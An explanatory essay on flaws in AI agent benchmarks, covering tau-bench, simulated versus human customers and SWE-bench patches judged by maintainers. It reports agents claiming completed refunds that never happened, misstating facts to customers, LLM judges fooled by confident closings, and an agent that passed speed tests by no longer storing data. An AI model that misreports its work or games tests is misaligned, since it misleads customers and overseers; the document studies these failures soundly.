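| Kimi K2 Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral Large 3, shop | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

The checks disqualified about 27% of GPT-5's successes and as many as 78% of Mistral's. They also changed the ranking on the shop tasks, where Mistral beat Kimi by τ-bench's own measure but scored lower when only successes that passed the checks counted.

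Some of the violations would cause real trouble. In one run, the customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. GPT-5 looked up the account, which was listed as "regular", then transferred the conversation to a human with a summary that described the customer as a Gold member. The agent passed because it had changed nothing in the database. In another run, Kimi moved a customer to the correct flight but gave the departure time as 5 p.m. when the recorded time was 11 p.m. The database was again correct, but the customer would have waited at the airport for six hours.

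An LLM judge, GPT-5, decided which runs broke a rule, using the policy, the expected result and the full transcript. The authors then read all 131 disqualified airline runs and agreed with the judge on 124. Removing the seven mistakes changes the results little. For instance, GPT-5's share of corrupt successes on the airline tasks falls from 27% to 25%. But this check finds only false alarms. If the judge missed violations in the runs it cleared, the true share is higher. GPT-5 also judged its own transcripts along with its competitors', and reading only the disqualified runs can't show whether it was more lenient with its own. The authors didn't read all the disqualified shop runs, where some of the largest drops occurred.

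The checks also give every violation the same weight. In one confirmed case, an agent said basic economy tickets can't be modified but didn't mention that customers may still pay to upgrade the cabin. That omission counts as much as the wrong departure time. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future. For now, the 27–78% range is the share of successes with at least one violation, however minor. The share that would have harmed a customer is probably a good deal smaller.

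### When the agent says it is done and the database disagrees

False successes are almost the reverse of corrupt ones. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for false successes in 9,876 τ²-bench conversations from a public leaderboard. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and did much better than GPT-4o had in 2024. They passed 78% of runs on the airline and shop tasks and 89% on the telecom tasks.

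In 45–48% of failed runs on the airline and shop tasks, the agent ended by claiming success. These false successes made up roughly one in ten of all airline and shop conversations. In a typical case, the agent might tell the customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card when the database contains no refund. The share varied widely between models, from 13% of GPT-5.2's failures to 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it replies, and there it tended to explain why the request should have gone through without checking whether it had.

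In telecom, only 15 failed runs, or 3% of failures, were false successes. A plausible explanation is that the customer can check whether the phone works, which makes a false claim hard to sustain. But telecom is the only one of the three domains where the customer has tools, and it differs from the others in many other ways, so the customer's ability to check may not be the reason.

None of these runs inflated a τ²-bench score, because Advani searched only among runs that the benchmark's grader had already marked as failures. A false success becomes a false positive only when the grader relies on what the agent says, as can happen in a live service that has no expected database to check against.

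### Why judges believe a confident ending

Advani tested whether judges can catch false successes, using five models with five different prompts, and gave three of the models the full task specification in a further test. Advani measured AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1.

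The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64. It scored 0.63 when given the task specification, which the agent had not seen. A simple classifier that counts words and pairs of words, giving more weight to rarer ones, scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. It took about a millisecond per conversation, while a judge took four seconds.

Confident language appears to be a large part of the judges' problem. Among failed runs, three of the judges rated those with confident closings 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed", on a scale from 0 to 1, than those that ended with an admission of failure. When an agent says it can't process a refund, the judge can tell from the message that the run failed. But "Your refund has been processed" reads the same whether or not the refund exists, so the judge has to check the tool results against the request and the policy. The closing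 message can't be the whole explanation, because deleting it raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64.

Part of the difficulty may come from how Advani labelled the runs. A failed run counted as a false success if its last message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and no phrase such as "I cannot". People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. But this method gives the same label to two different errors. An agent might report a refund it never made, or it might exchange a desk lamp for the wrong model, as GPT-4o did in one of the τ-bench examples, and then accurately report that exchange. In the second case, the message matches the tool results, so a judge could detect the error only by working out which lamp the customer should have received.

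The labels may also make the classifier look better than it is. A run was labeled a false success only if its closing message contained certain phrases. Real successes didn't have to meet that condition, and many correct airline runs end in a refusal, so a classifier could gain a lot just by detecting which conversations end with a completed action. Advani retrained it without its 30 most useful words and phrases, and without the closing message at all, and its accuracy barely changed. The classifier therefore probably doesn't depend on the wording of the closing message, although earlier messages may contain the same clue.

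A second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids the phrase matching because its agents record in a database whether they think they succeeded. In 76% of the failed runs that included such a record, the agent had recorded a success. A similar classifier scored 0.95 at separating these false claims from admitted failures, but a company needs one that can separate them from true claims of success.

One of the paper's comparisons is misleading. If reviewers read the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier is said to find 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. The published precision figures (the share of flagged conversations that really are false successes) show that the two were not tested on the same mix. For any sample,

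share of false successes = (share flagged × precision) / share found

For the classifier this gives 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%. For the judge it gives 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%. If 45% of a sample is false successes, a judge that flags 10% of the sample can find at most 22% of them, even if every flag is correct. The AUROC figures don't depend on the mix in this way, so the classifier still leads on that measure, but its practical advantage is smaller than the gap between 72% and 13% suggests.

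A company also couldn't simply install the classifier. When it was trained on airline conversations and tested on shop conversations, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.7. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest version's AUROC back to between 0.79 and 0.83. Half of the conversations it flagged at the 10% setting were false alarms, so somebody would still have to read them.

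The judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) are now old. A newer judge with narrower questions may do better, since 95% of GPT-5's airline disqualifications in the corrupt-success study held up. But that task was easier in one respect, because a judge only has to compare two lines of the same transcript to see that an agent wrote "Gold" after reading "regular". The 95% figure is also a different measure, because it leaves out the cases GPT-5 missed. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, and neither shows how well a current model would catch false successes.

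In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) required agents on τ²-bench's telecom tasks to end each message to the customer with a tag for the stage the task had reached, then compared the tags with the state of the system. Some reports were too optimistic. In a related run without a customer, a GPT model measured a connection at 27.5 megabits per second, when the task required at least 200, and declared the job done. But GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash often understated their progress after finishing a task. They named the right stage in only 48–64% of messages at that point, compared with 74–100% in the middle of a task, and every wrong tag at the end named an earlier stage. Some of these agents may have read "completed" as "the customer's problem is solved", which isn't true when they hand the customer to a human. A system that relied on such reports would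 sometimes keep working on a task that was already complete, or mark it as a failure.

### Good runs that fail

The same experiment produced a false negative. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% at every stage because it put its tags inside a wrapper of JSON, a data format that programs read, and the grading program could not find them there. When Wang and colleagues removed the wrapper, the score rose to 99.6% before the agent's first action and 100% in the middle of the task. The agent did break the required format, which would matter to any software waiting for the tag, but a reader who saw only the zeros would wrongly conclude that it could not track its progress.

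Faulty customer scripts can also cause good runs to be marked as failures. GPT-4o failed 40 of τ-bench's 115 shop tasks in one pass. Yao and colleagues traced four of those failures to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then corrected. Four bad scripts have little effect on a weak agent's score, but they would account for half the failures of an agent that makes only four real mistakes.

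Good outcomes that nobody foresaw are a harder problem, like the loophole Opus 4.5 found in an airline's policy. Cao and colleagues describe a customer with a family emergency who wants to cancel a basic economy ticket and has no insurance. GPT-5 correctly refuses to cancel the ticket, change its date or add insurance afterwards. It then finds a new flight for $186, and the customer agrees to buy it. The policy allows agents to make bookings, and the task's written criteria require only that the old reservation stay unchanged. But the expected database contains no new reservation, so GPT-5 would have failed instead of passing if it had completed the purchase.

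The run passed by accident. The simulated customer put the marker that ends the conversation in the same message as its final yes, so the conversation ended before GPT-5 could make the booking. The judge correctly faulted GPT-5 for an earlier attempt to transfer the customer to a human after the customer had refused, but it also blamed GPT-5 for the missing booking, which was the simulator's fault. The same thing happened in another run with a $771 booking.

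## Simulated customers compared with real people

The simulated customers that cut off GPT-5's bookings made a mistake that is easy to see in the transcript. A simulated customer can also distort a score without making a mistake, if it is easier or harder to serve than a real person. Two studies from 2026 measured that difference on τ-bench. Both kept the agent and the tasks fixed, gave people the scripts that a language model normally receives, and graded the results with τ-bench's program.

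### Eighteen shopping tasks in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran all 115 shop tasks three times with each customer model.

| Model playing the customer | GPT-4o's success rate as the agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
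| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The agent is the same in every row, but its score varies by almost 9 points. Some of that variation may come from newer models having seen τ-bench's tasks in their training data.

To choose tasks for the comparison with people, the researchers had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times on each shop task. They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by the number of successes, from none to five, and took three from each level, for a total of 18. One was the keyboard and thermostat exchange, which GPT-4o had completed four times out of five. They then recruited nine groups of about 40 people each, except the smallest, which had 22. Six groups were from the United States, divided by dialect and age, and the other three were young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person carried out four tasks in a chat window, two from the harder levels and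 two from the easier ones.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of its conversations with US participants, compared with an average of 50% over the six levels with simulated customers. The differences were larger at some levels, and in both directions. GPT-4o succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three out of five simulated conversations.

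### Calibration error

Seshadri and colleagues sum up these gaps with a version of *expected calibration error*, which normally compares a program's stated confidence with how often it is right. For each difficulty level i, write hᵢ for the success rate with people, sᵢ for the success rate with simulated customers and wᵢ for the share of human conversations at that level. Then

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

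Here is an invented example with three levels.

| Level | Share of conversations | Simulated customers | People | Gap in points | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.25 | 10% | 30% | 20 | 5.0 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 50% | 40% | 10 | 5.0 |
| Easy | 0.25 | 90% | 80% | 10 | 2.5 |

The calibration error is 12.5 points, but the overall success rates, 50% and 47.5%, differ by only 2.5 points because the differences on the hard tasks partly offset those on the others. In the real study, the calibration error for US participants was 15.1 points.

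### Dialect, age and country

Participants from the United States described their everyday English as mostly Standard American English or mostly African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of the first group's tasks and 39.4% of the second's.

| Age of US participants | Success rate, Standard American English | Success rate, African American Vernacular English | Calibration error in points, Standard American English | Calibration error in points, African American Vernacular English |
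|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55+ | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |

The dialect gap remained clear (p < 0.001) in a statistical model that accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It grew from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest, although the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people. Among the young adults outside the United States, the agent succeeded on 46.2% of tasks in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya. The calibration errors were 18.9, 17.6 and 15.6 points, respectively. The differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

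A company that tested this agent with simulated customers would get a single figure, 50%, which is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The researchers kept only White participants in the first group and only Black participants in the second, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. The agent took a correct action with wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of conversations with African American Vernacular English speakers, compared with 25.2% for the other group.

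### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) covered far more tasks and simulators in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, then had 31 models play the customer on the same tasks. Three separate groups of people each covered every task, so the researchers could compare people with other people as well as with simulators.

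Their User-Sim Index runs from 0 to 100 and is the plain average of six parts. The best of the 31 simulators was DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Part | What it compares | People with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information pattern | How much detail customers give, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Expressions of doubt or certainty, and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 |
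| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes | 100 × (1 − calibration error) | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | Answers to a survey after the conversation | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The first four parts count features of the customer's messages. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

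100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of its messages and people did in 15.3% of theirs, for a score of 100 × (2 × 15.3) / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, for a score of about 7 by the same formula. The ratings part is 100 minus the average difference between the simulator's survey answers and people's, with each difference expressed as a percentage of the question's scale.

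Stronger models were often worse at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

The index measures how often a behaviour occurs, not whether it occurs at the right moment. The error-reaction part, for example, counts words such as "frustrated" and "instead" in all of a customer's messages, whether or not the agent has just made an error. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from a different research group, tested how much such measures miss. The group damaged a simulator in ten ways, for instance by telling it to approve broken work, pursue a different goal or favour one agent. The index's behavioural measures detected none of the ten faults, and three other published sets of measures detected five or six each. The group's own measures caught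 all ten, but it had also designed the faults. The setting was different too, because the group tested on people building apps and documents with an agent, while the index was made for customer service.

### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. With most of the general-purpose simulators it did better, and its highest rate was 77.8%.

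For example, suppose a customer called Ana has bought two kettles and wants to return the newer one for a refund to her card, not a gift card. A typical simulated Ana opens with "Hi! I'd like to return the kettle from order 1041, please. I'm Ana Ruiz, postcode 19122, and I'd like the refund on my original card. Thank you!" If the agent opens the older order by mistake, the simulated Ana replies, "Sorry for the confusion! It's 1041, the one delivered on Tuesday. Could you check that one instead?"

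A real Ana might write "kettle's rubbish, sending it back". When the agent asks for her name and postcode, she types "ana ruiz 19122". When it opens the older order and asks her to confirm the return, she answers "no". It asks what is wrong, and she replies "wrong kettle". She hasn't mentioned the card because the agent hasn't asked about it.

The simulated Ana's first message contains everything the agent needs. With the real Ana, the agent has to work out what is missing, ask for it and keep track of the answers over several messages. An agent that never asks where the refund should go would pass with the simulated Ana but could easily fail with the real one. There was a similar difference in one of the recorded shop tasks, the return of an air purifier. GPT-4o, playing the customer, finished in three turns. A person took eight, partly because the agent couldn't find the account from the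 name and postcode at first and partly because the person didn't know which order it was.

The words "please" and "thank you" probably matter less than the full sentences that come with them. In the air purifier task, the simulated customer used one sentence to confirm that it wanted to return "only the air purifier", name the order and choose the refund method. If a person types "fine", the agent has to decide whether that counts as the explicit yes that the shop's policy requires. When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to be less polite, the agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%. That is a difference of three runs out of 90, which is weak evidence either way.

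Simulated customers help the agent most obviously when it makes a mistake. The simulated Ana noticed the agent's mistake, took the blame and supplied the correction, while the real Ana only rejected the result and left the agent to work out which part was wrong. On an airline task, Zhou and colleagues recorded a person repeating "Wrong reservation", whereas GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and suggested something else for the agent to do. But an agreeable customer can also lower the agent's score by letting a wrong change go through. In the same GPT-4o conversation, the agent pointed out that a reservation was for a different trip, and GPT-4o still asked the agent to add three bags to that reservation.

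Conversations with simulated customers and real people tend to fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations from each group. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and 24.5% of the human ones, while the customer alone was at fault in 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. Developers who worked only from simulated failures would spend much of their time on the agent's own mistakes and less on what it should do when a customer misreads an option or forgets half of a request.

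Simulated customers also rate agents more favorably than people do. On a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1's survey answers averaged 1.11 points higher than people's. People also often disagreed with τ-bench's grader. Zhou and colleagues found that participants judged 33% of the passing runs unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 70.6% of the failing runs successful. The grader may still have been right about some of those failing runs, because participants couldn't see the database and some presumably believed an agent that reported a change it had not made correctly.

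### Whether the two studies disagree

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderate ones, while Zhou and colleagues conclude that it inflates success. On average, the results point in the same direction, since GPT-4o also did slightly worse with US participants than with simulated customers. The papers conflict on the hardest tasks, and part of that conflict may come from how Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks. This explanation is an inference from the published design, and neither paper makes it.

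The researchers labelled a task 0% if it failed in all five simulated runs, then compared people's results with that 0%. But a task that the agent completes 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Some tasks at the bottom level were therefore probably unlucky, and would do better on any new set of runs, with simulated customers or with people. Likewise, some tasks at the top level were probably lucky and would do worse on new runs, an effect called regression to the mean.

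A rough estimate of the effect assumes that true success rates from 0% to 100% are equally common among tasks. A task with k successes in five simulated runs then has an expected true rate of (k + 1) / 7. Tasks that failed all five runs would succeed in about 14% of new simulated runs, and tasks that passed all five would succeed in about 86%. Even if people behaved exactly like the simulator, the calibration error would be about 8.6 points, more than half of the 15.1 that the study reports for US participants.

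The same assumption accounts for another of the study's results. When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They take this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt, but repeating the five runs with the same prompt would also be expected to move about 11 tasks. They also gave the simulated customer a name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. Calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants and rose by 8.6 for Kenyan ones, but they re-sorted the tasks here too, so both changes could be largely noise.

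This inference is weaker if the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails most tasks, because chance then has less effect on the results. It also leaves much unexplained. On the hardest tasks, the agent got 30.8% with people, more than twice the 14% that chance would predict, perhaps because GPT-4o misread some scripts the same way every time while people read them in different ways. Regression to the mean also can't explain the result on the moderate tasks, where it predicts about 57% and the agent got 39.0% with people, though that level has only three tasks and 15 simulated runs. None of this affects the dialect gap, which compares people with people.

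Zhou and colleagues avoid most of this problem by averaging each task's difficulty over all the simulators, so a few unlucky runs barely change its difficulty label. They found a calibration error of 9.6 points for GPT-4o as a customer and 8.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the latter being the same as for people compared with other people. Their term "easy mode" therefore describes most simulators on average, but with some of them the agent succeeded about as often as it did with people, even though those simulators wrote very differently from people.

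Their figure for people may also be a little high. GPT-5 scored every human conversation for how well the participant played the role and answered the survey, and the researchers kept only those that passed. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers considered acceptable. Such filtering tends to remove careless or confused customers, whom a real shop still has to serve.

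### Paid participants and old agents

The people in both studies were paid volunteers following a script, with none of their own money at stake. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. A real customer returning a kettle knows which one is broken without checking a task description, so some of the misunderstandings that participants caused would disappear. But a real customer also has reason to argue, come back the next day, or give up and phone instead.

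Each study also tested only one agent with people, and both agents are now old. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and several generations of models have followed GPT-5.2. A newer agent may ask better questions when a customer says little, which would narrow the gap between people and simulators. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that five simulators ranked in roughly the same order, but they had no new human conversations for comparison.

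### What simulation is still good for

Testing with real people is slower than testing with simulated customers. Participants in the four-country study needed about 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, so one run through τ-bench's 165 tasks would take roughly 24 to 27 hours of participants' time, not counting recruitment and checking. A developer who changes a prompt can get simulated results the same day, for less than a dollar per shop task, and can repeat the test the next day.

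Sun, Lu and colleagues make the same case for shopping assistants in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), since an assistant can change every week while a user study takes weeks to plan and run. They had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then built a simulated "twin" of each person to repeat the tasks. The twins took a similar number of turns and usually matched their person's decision on whether to buy anything (an F1 score of 0.9, combining precision and recall), but only about 2% chose the same product. Twins like these might show whether a new version of the assistant puts people off buying, but not whether it leads them to the right product.

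Simulation could also be good at comparing agents even if it scores them all too high, provided it inflates every score by about the same amount. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested this with nine agents and six simulators, replaying 351 real sessions. They ranked the agents by the simulated users' reactions and compared the result with a ranking based on real users' reactions. A language model labelled both sets of reactions. The best simulator had a Kendall's τ, a measure of how similar two rankings are, of 0.67. With nine agents and no ties, it put 30 of the 36 pairs in the same order as real users did. Another simulator, built on Claude Sonnet 5, had a τ of 0.44, or 26 pairs out of 36.

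A developer can probably trust a large difference between two agents in simulation, but not a small one. A simulator can also miss a difference altogether. In one replayed session, the user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files, and another delivered only text prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers use simulators to compare agents broadly, then have people carry out a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Developers would report whether the ranking stays the same.

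### Training more faithful simulators

Prompting alone doesn't seem to make simulated customers behave like real people. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real people. But the model expressed doubt roughly twice as often as people did and showed less emotion than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

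In a later paper, *OdysSim*, the same team (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that the difficulty comes from training assistants to be helpful, which pulls models towards one agreeable manner and is hard to undo. The researchers instead started from a model without that training and taught it from 21.4 million interactions, including chat logs, forum threads and psychology experiments. The resulting model has only 8 billion parameters but scored 93.2 for error reaction on τ-bench, against 93.5 when people were compared with each other.

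For *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator of similar size on human conversations, including some in which people had written down why they sent each message. They also rewarded it for showing 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing requirements halfway through or not answering a clarifying question. Its calibration error on τ-bench was 6.9 points, compared with 18.8 when GPT-5.5 played the customer and 8.1 between different groups of people. Its communication style was still far from human, scoring 52 against 87 for people, so a simulator can apparently make tasks about as hard as people do without writing like them.

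The paper also reports that an agent succeeds 82% to 84% of the time with simulators based on three leading models, compared with 63.6% with people. These rates may come from different agents. The 63.6% is identical to the figure that Zhou and colleagues obtained with GPT-5.2 as the agent, while Phan and colleagues name GPT-5.5. If so, some of the 20-point gap reflects a better agent, and the calibration errors would be affected too.

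A simulator that lowers an assistant's success rate isn't necessarily realistic either. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work by Naous and colleagues in which simulators trained on real users' messages made assistants look substantially worse. Zhou and colleagues included a simulator from that line of work, UserLM-8B, among their 31, and GPT-5.2 did worse with it than with people. They put this down to the simulator's trouble following a complicated script. It sometimes even introduced itself as a customer service agent instead of a customer. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) presents a simulator rewarded both for keeping to its task and for fooling a second model that tries to tell it from a person.

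## Code that passes its tests and is refused by maintainers

A bug can usually be fixed correctly in many ways, unlike a customer's return, which leaves the database in only one correct state. Testers of coding agents therefore run the new code and check its behavior, not how it is written. *Maintainers*, the people who look after a software project, also care how the code is written because they may have to read and change it for years.

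### How a bug report becomes a test

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each task began as an *issue*, a public report of a bug or missing feature. A developer later resolved it with a *pull request*, a proposed change that maintainers review and may *merge* into the project. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark recreates the situation before that fix. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood at the time. It returns a *patch*, which is a set of lines to remove and add. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent hasn't seen:

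- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests already passed before the fix, and they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

The agent passes only if every test in both groups passes.

Many tasks in the original SWE-bench were vague or had unfair tests. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the benchmark, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this smaller set as a more reliable measure, and AI companies soon quoted scores on it whenever they released a model.

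One of the 500 tasks comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django checks new usernames against this pattern:

`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The part in square brackets lists the permitted characters, and `\w` covers letters, digits and the underscore. The `$` is meant to mark the end of the name, but in Python it also matches just before a final line break, so a username that ends in a line break gets through. The human developer replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

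Now imagine an agent that rewrites more of the pattern for Django's English-letters version of the check:

`^[A-Za-z0-9.@+-]+\Z`

Suppose the hidden tests check that Django accepts "glenn" and "jean-marc" and rejects a name ending in a line break. This invented patch passes those tests, but it also drops the underscore from the pattern, so a website using this check would now reject "mary_ann". A maintainer would probably notice, because the error message just below the pattern lists underscores among the allowed characters.

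One extra test would catch this mistake, but the original developer had little reason to write it. Developers mostly test for mistakes that their own change could cause, and changing `$` to `\Z` can't remove the underscore. The benchmark then uses those tests to grade patches that work in different ways.

### Eighteen issues reviewed by METR

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared test results with reviewers' judgments of the code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 submissions, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge.

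None of the four passing submissions included adequate tests. Three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and one got the core of the task wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole task. It describes these estimates as very rough.

One issue required a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji stored as several characters. The human version starts cutting straight away, while the agent's version first checks the type of each argument and raises an error if one is wrong. The issue doesn't require these checks, and the tests that METR published for it never supply an argument of the wrong type, so they would give the same result with or without the checks. Whether the checks are useful or clutter depends on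 the project's conventions, which its maintainers know best.

This first study was small, and its reviewers weren't the projects' own maintainers. It also had no comparison group of human-written patches, so it couldn't show how many human-written patches the reviewers would have refused.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR's second study, in March 2026, fixed most of these problems. Four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and nobody told them which patches were which.

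Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so they evidently disagree with each other, or with their own earlier decisions, about what is good enough. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest acceptance rate anyone could expect and divided the AI acceptance rates by it.

The five models made 475 attempts in total, and 265 of them (56%) passed the tests. Based on the published figures, maintainers accepted an estimated 21% or so of all attempts, about 35 percentage points less than the pass rate, if every patch that failed the tests counts as refused.

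adjusted acceptance = 21% / 0.68 ≈ 31%

The gap then shrinks from 35 points to about 25, close to the 24.2 points that METR calculated from the full data. Nearly half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

The baseline rests on only 47 human patches, so its true value could plausibly range from about 55% to 81%. The same calculation would then give a gap of 18 to 30 points. METR's stated standard error of 2.7 points leaves out this uncertainty. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers wrongly refuse good AI patches as often as good human ones.

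Maintainers gave one main reason for each refusal. Some patches didn't solve the reported problem, or had bugs. Others solved it but broke something elsewhere in the project. Many were refused only for poor code quality, which includes wordy code and code that ignores the project's standards. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 replaced many failures with patches whose only fault was code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

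Quality complaints could just be a matter of taste, so METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as good enough if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, but the AI scores were still roughly half of the AI test scores.

It is less clear whether the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance is growing. Acceptance rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference could easily be chance. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the gap shrank over time.

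METR's most important caveat is that the agents had one attempt and got no feedback from the maintainers. A human developer whose patch is too wordy gets a comment, fixes it and tries again. Many of the refused patches might have needed only one such round, and better instructions might have prevented other refusals. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. The review also differed from normal practice. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the gap look too large. But METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which all four passing submissions in the first study lacked, and this could make it look too small. The 24-point gap was measured on five models that are now old.

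### A database that stopped storing data

The missing underscore got through because the tests didn't check a requirement that the project had written down. Other bad code passes because nobody wrote the requirement down. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) summarises a talk in which Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described an extreme case. An agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark generated its test values from a predictable formula, so the new program kept only the formula's starting number and recalculated each value when needed.

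Stoica and seven co-authors use this case to separate two causes of failure. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe software development as a loop that runs until

E(P, R, M) = pass

P is the program, R is the list of requirements, M is the description of the conditions in which the program will run, and E is the evaluator, such as a set of tests. R only approximates what people want, and the difference is the *requirement gap*. For example, nobody had written that a database must keep the data its users give it, because that seemed too obvious. M only approximates the real world, and the difference is the *model gap* ("model" here means the description M, not a language model). For example, the benchmark's values were predictable, unlike real customers' data.

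This particular trick would have failed with random test values, but there would still have been no written requirement that the store keep its data. Adding that requirement would not have made the test values more realistic.

The underscore belongs to a third category, the *evaluation gap*, in which the program breaks a written requirement under the expected conditions and the evaluator passes it anyway. More thorough tests can narrow this gap, and a mathematical proof can close it. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally prove the other two gaps closed, because people discover what they want by using a program and the world keeps changing. They allow exceptions for tightly bounded tasks. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, each with an obvious right answer. Even then, a proof that the sums are correct doesn't cover the circuit's speed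 or power use.

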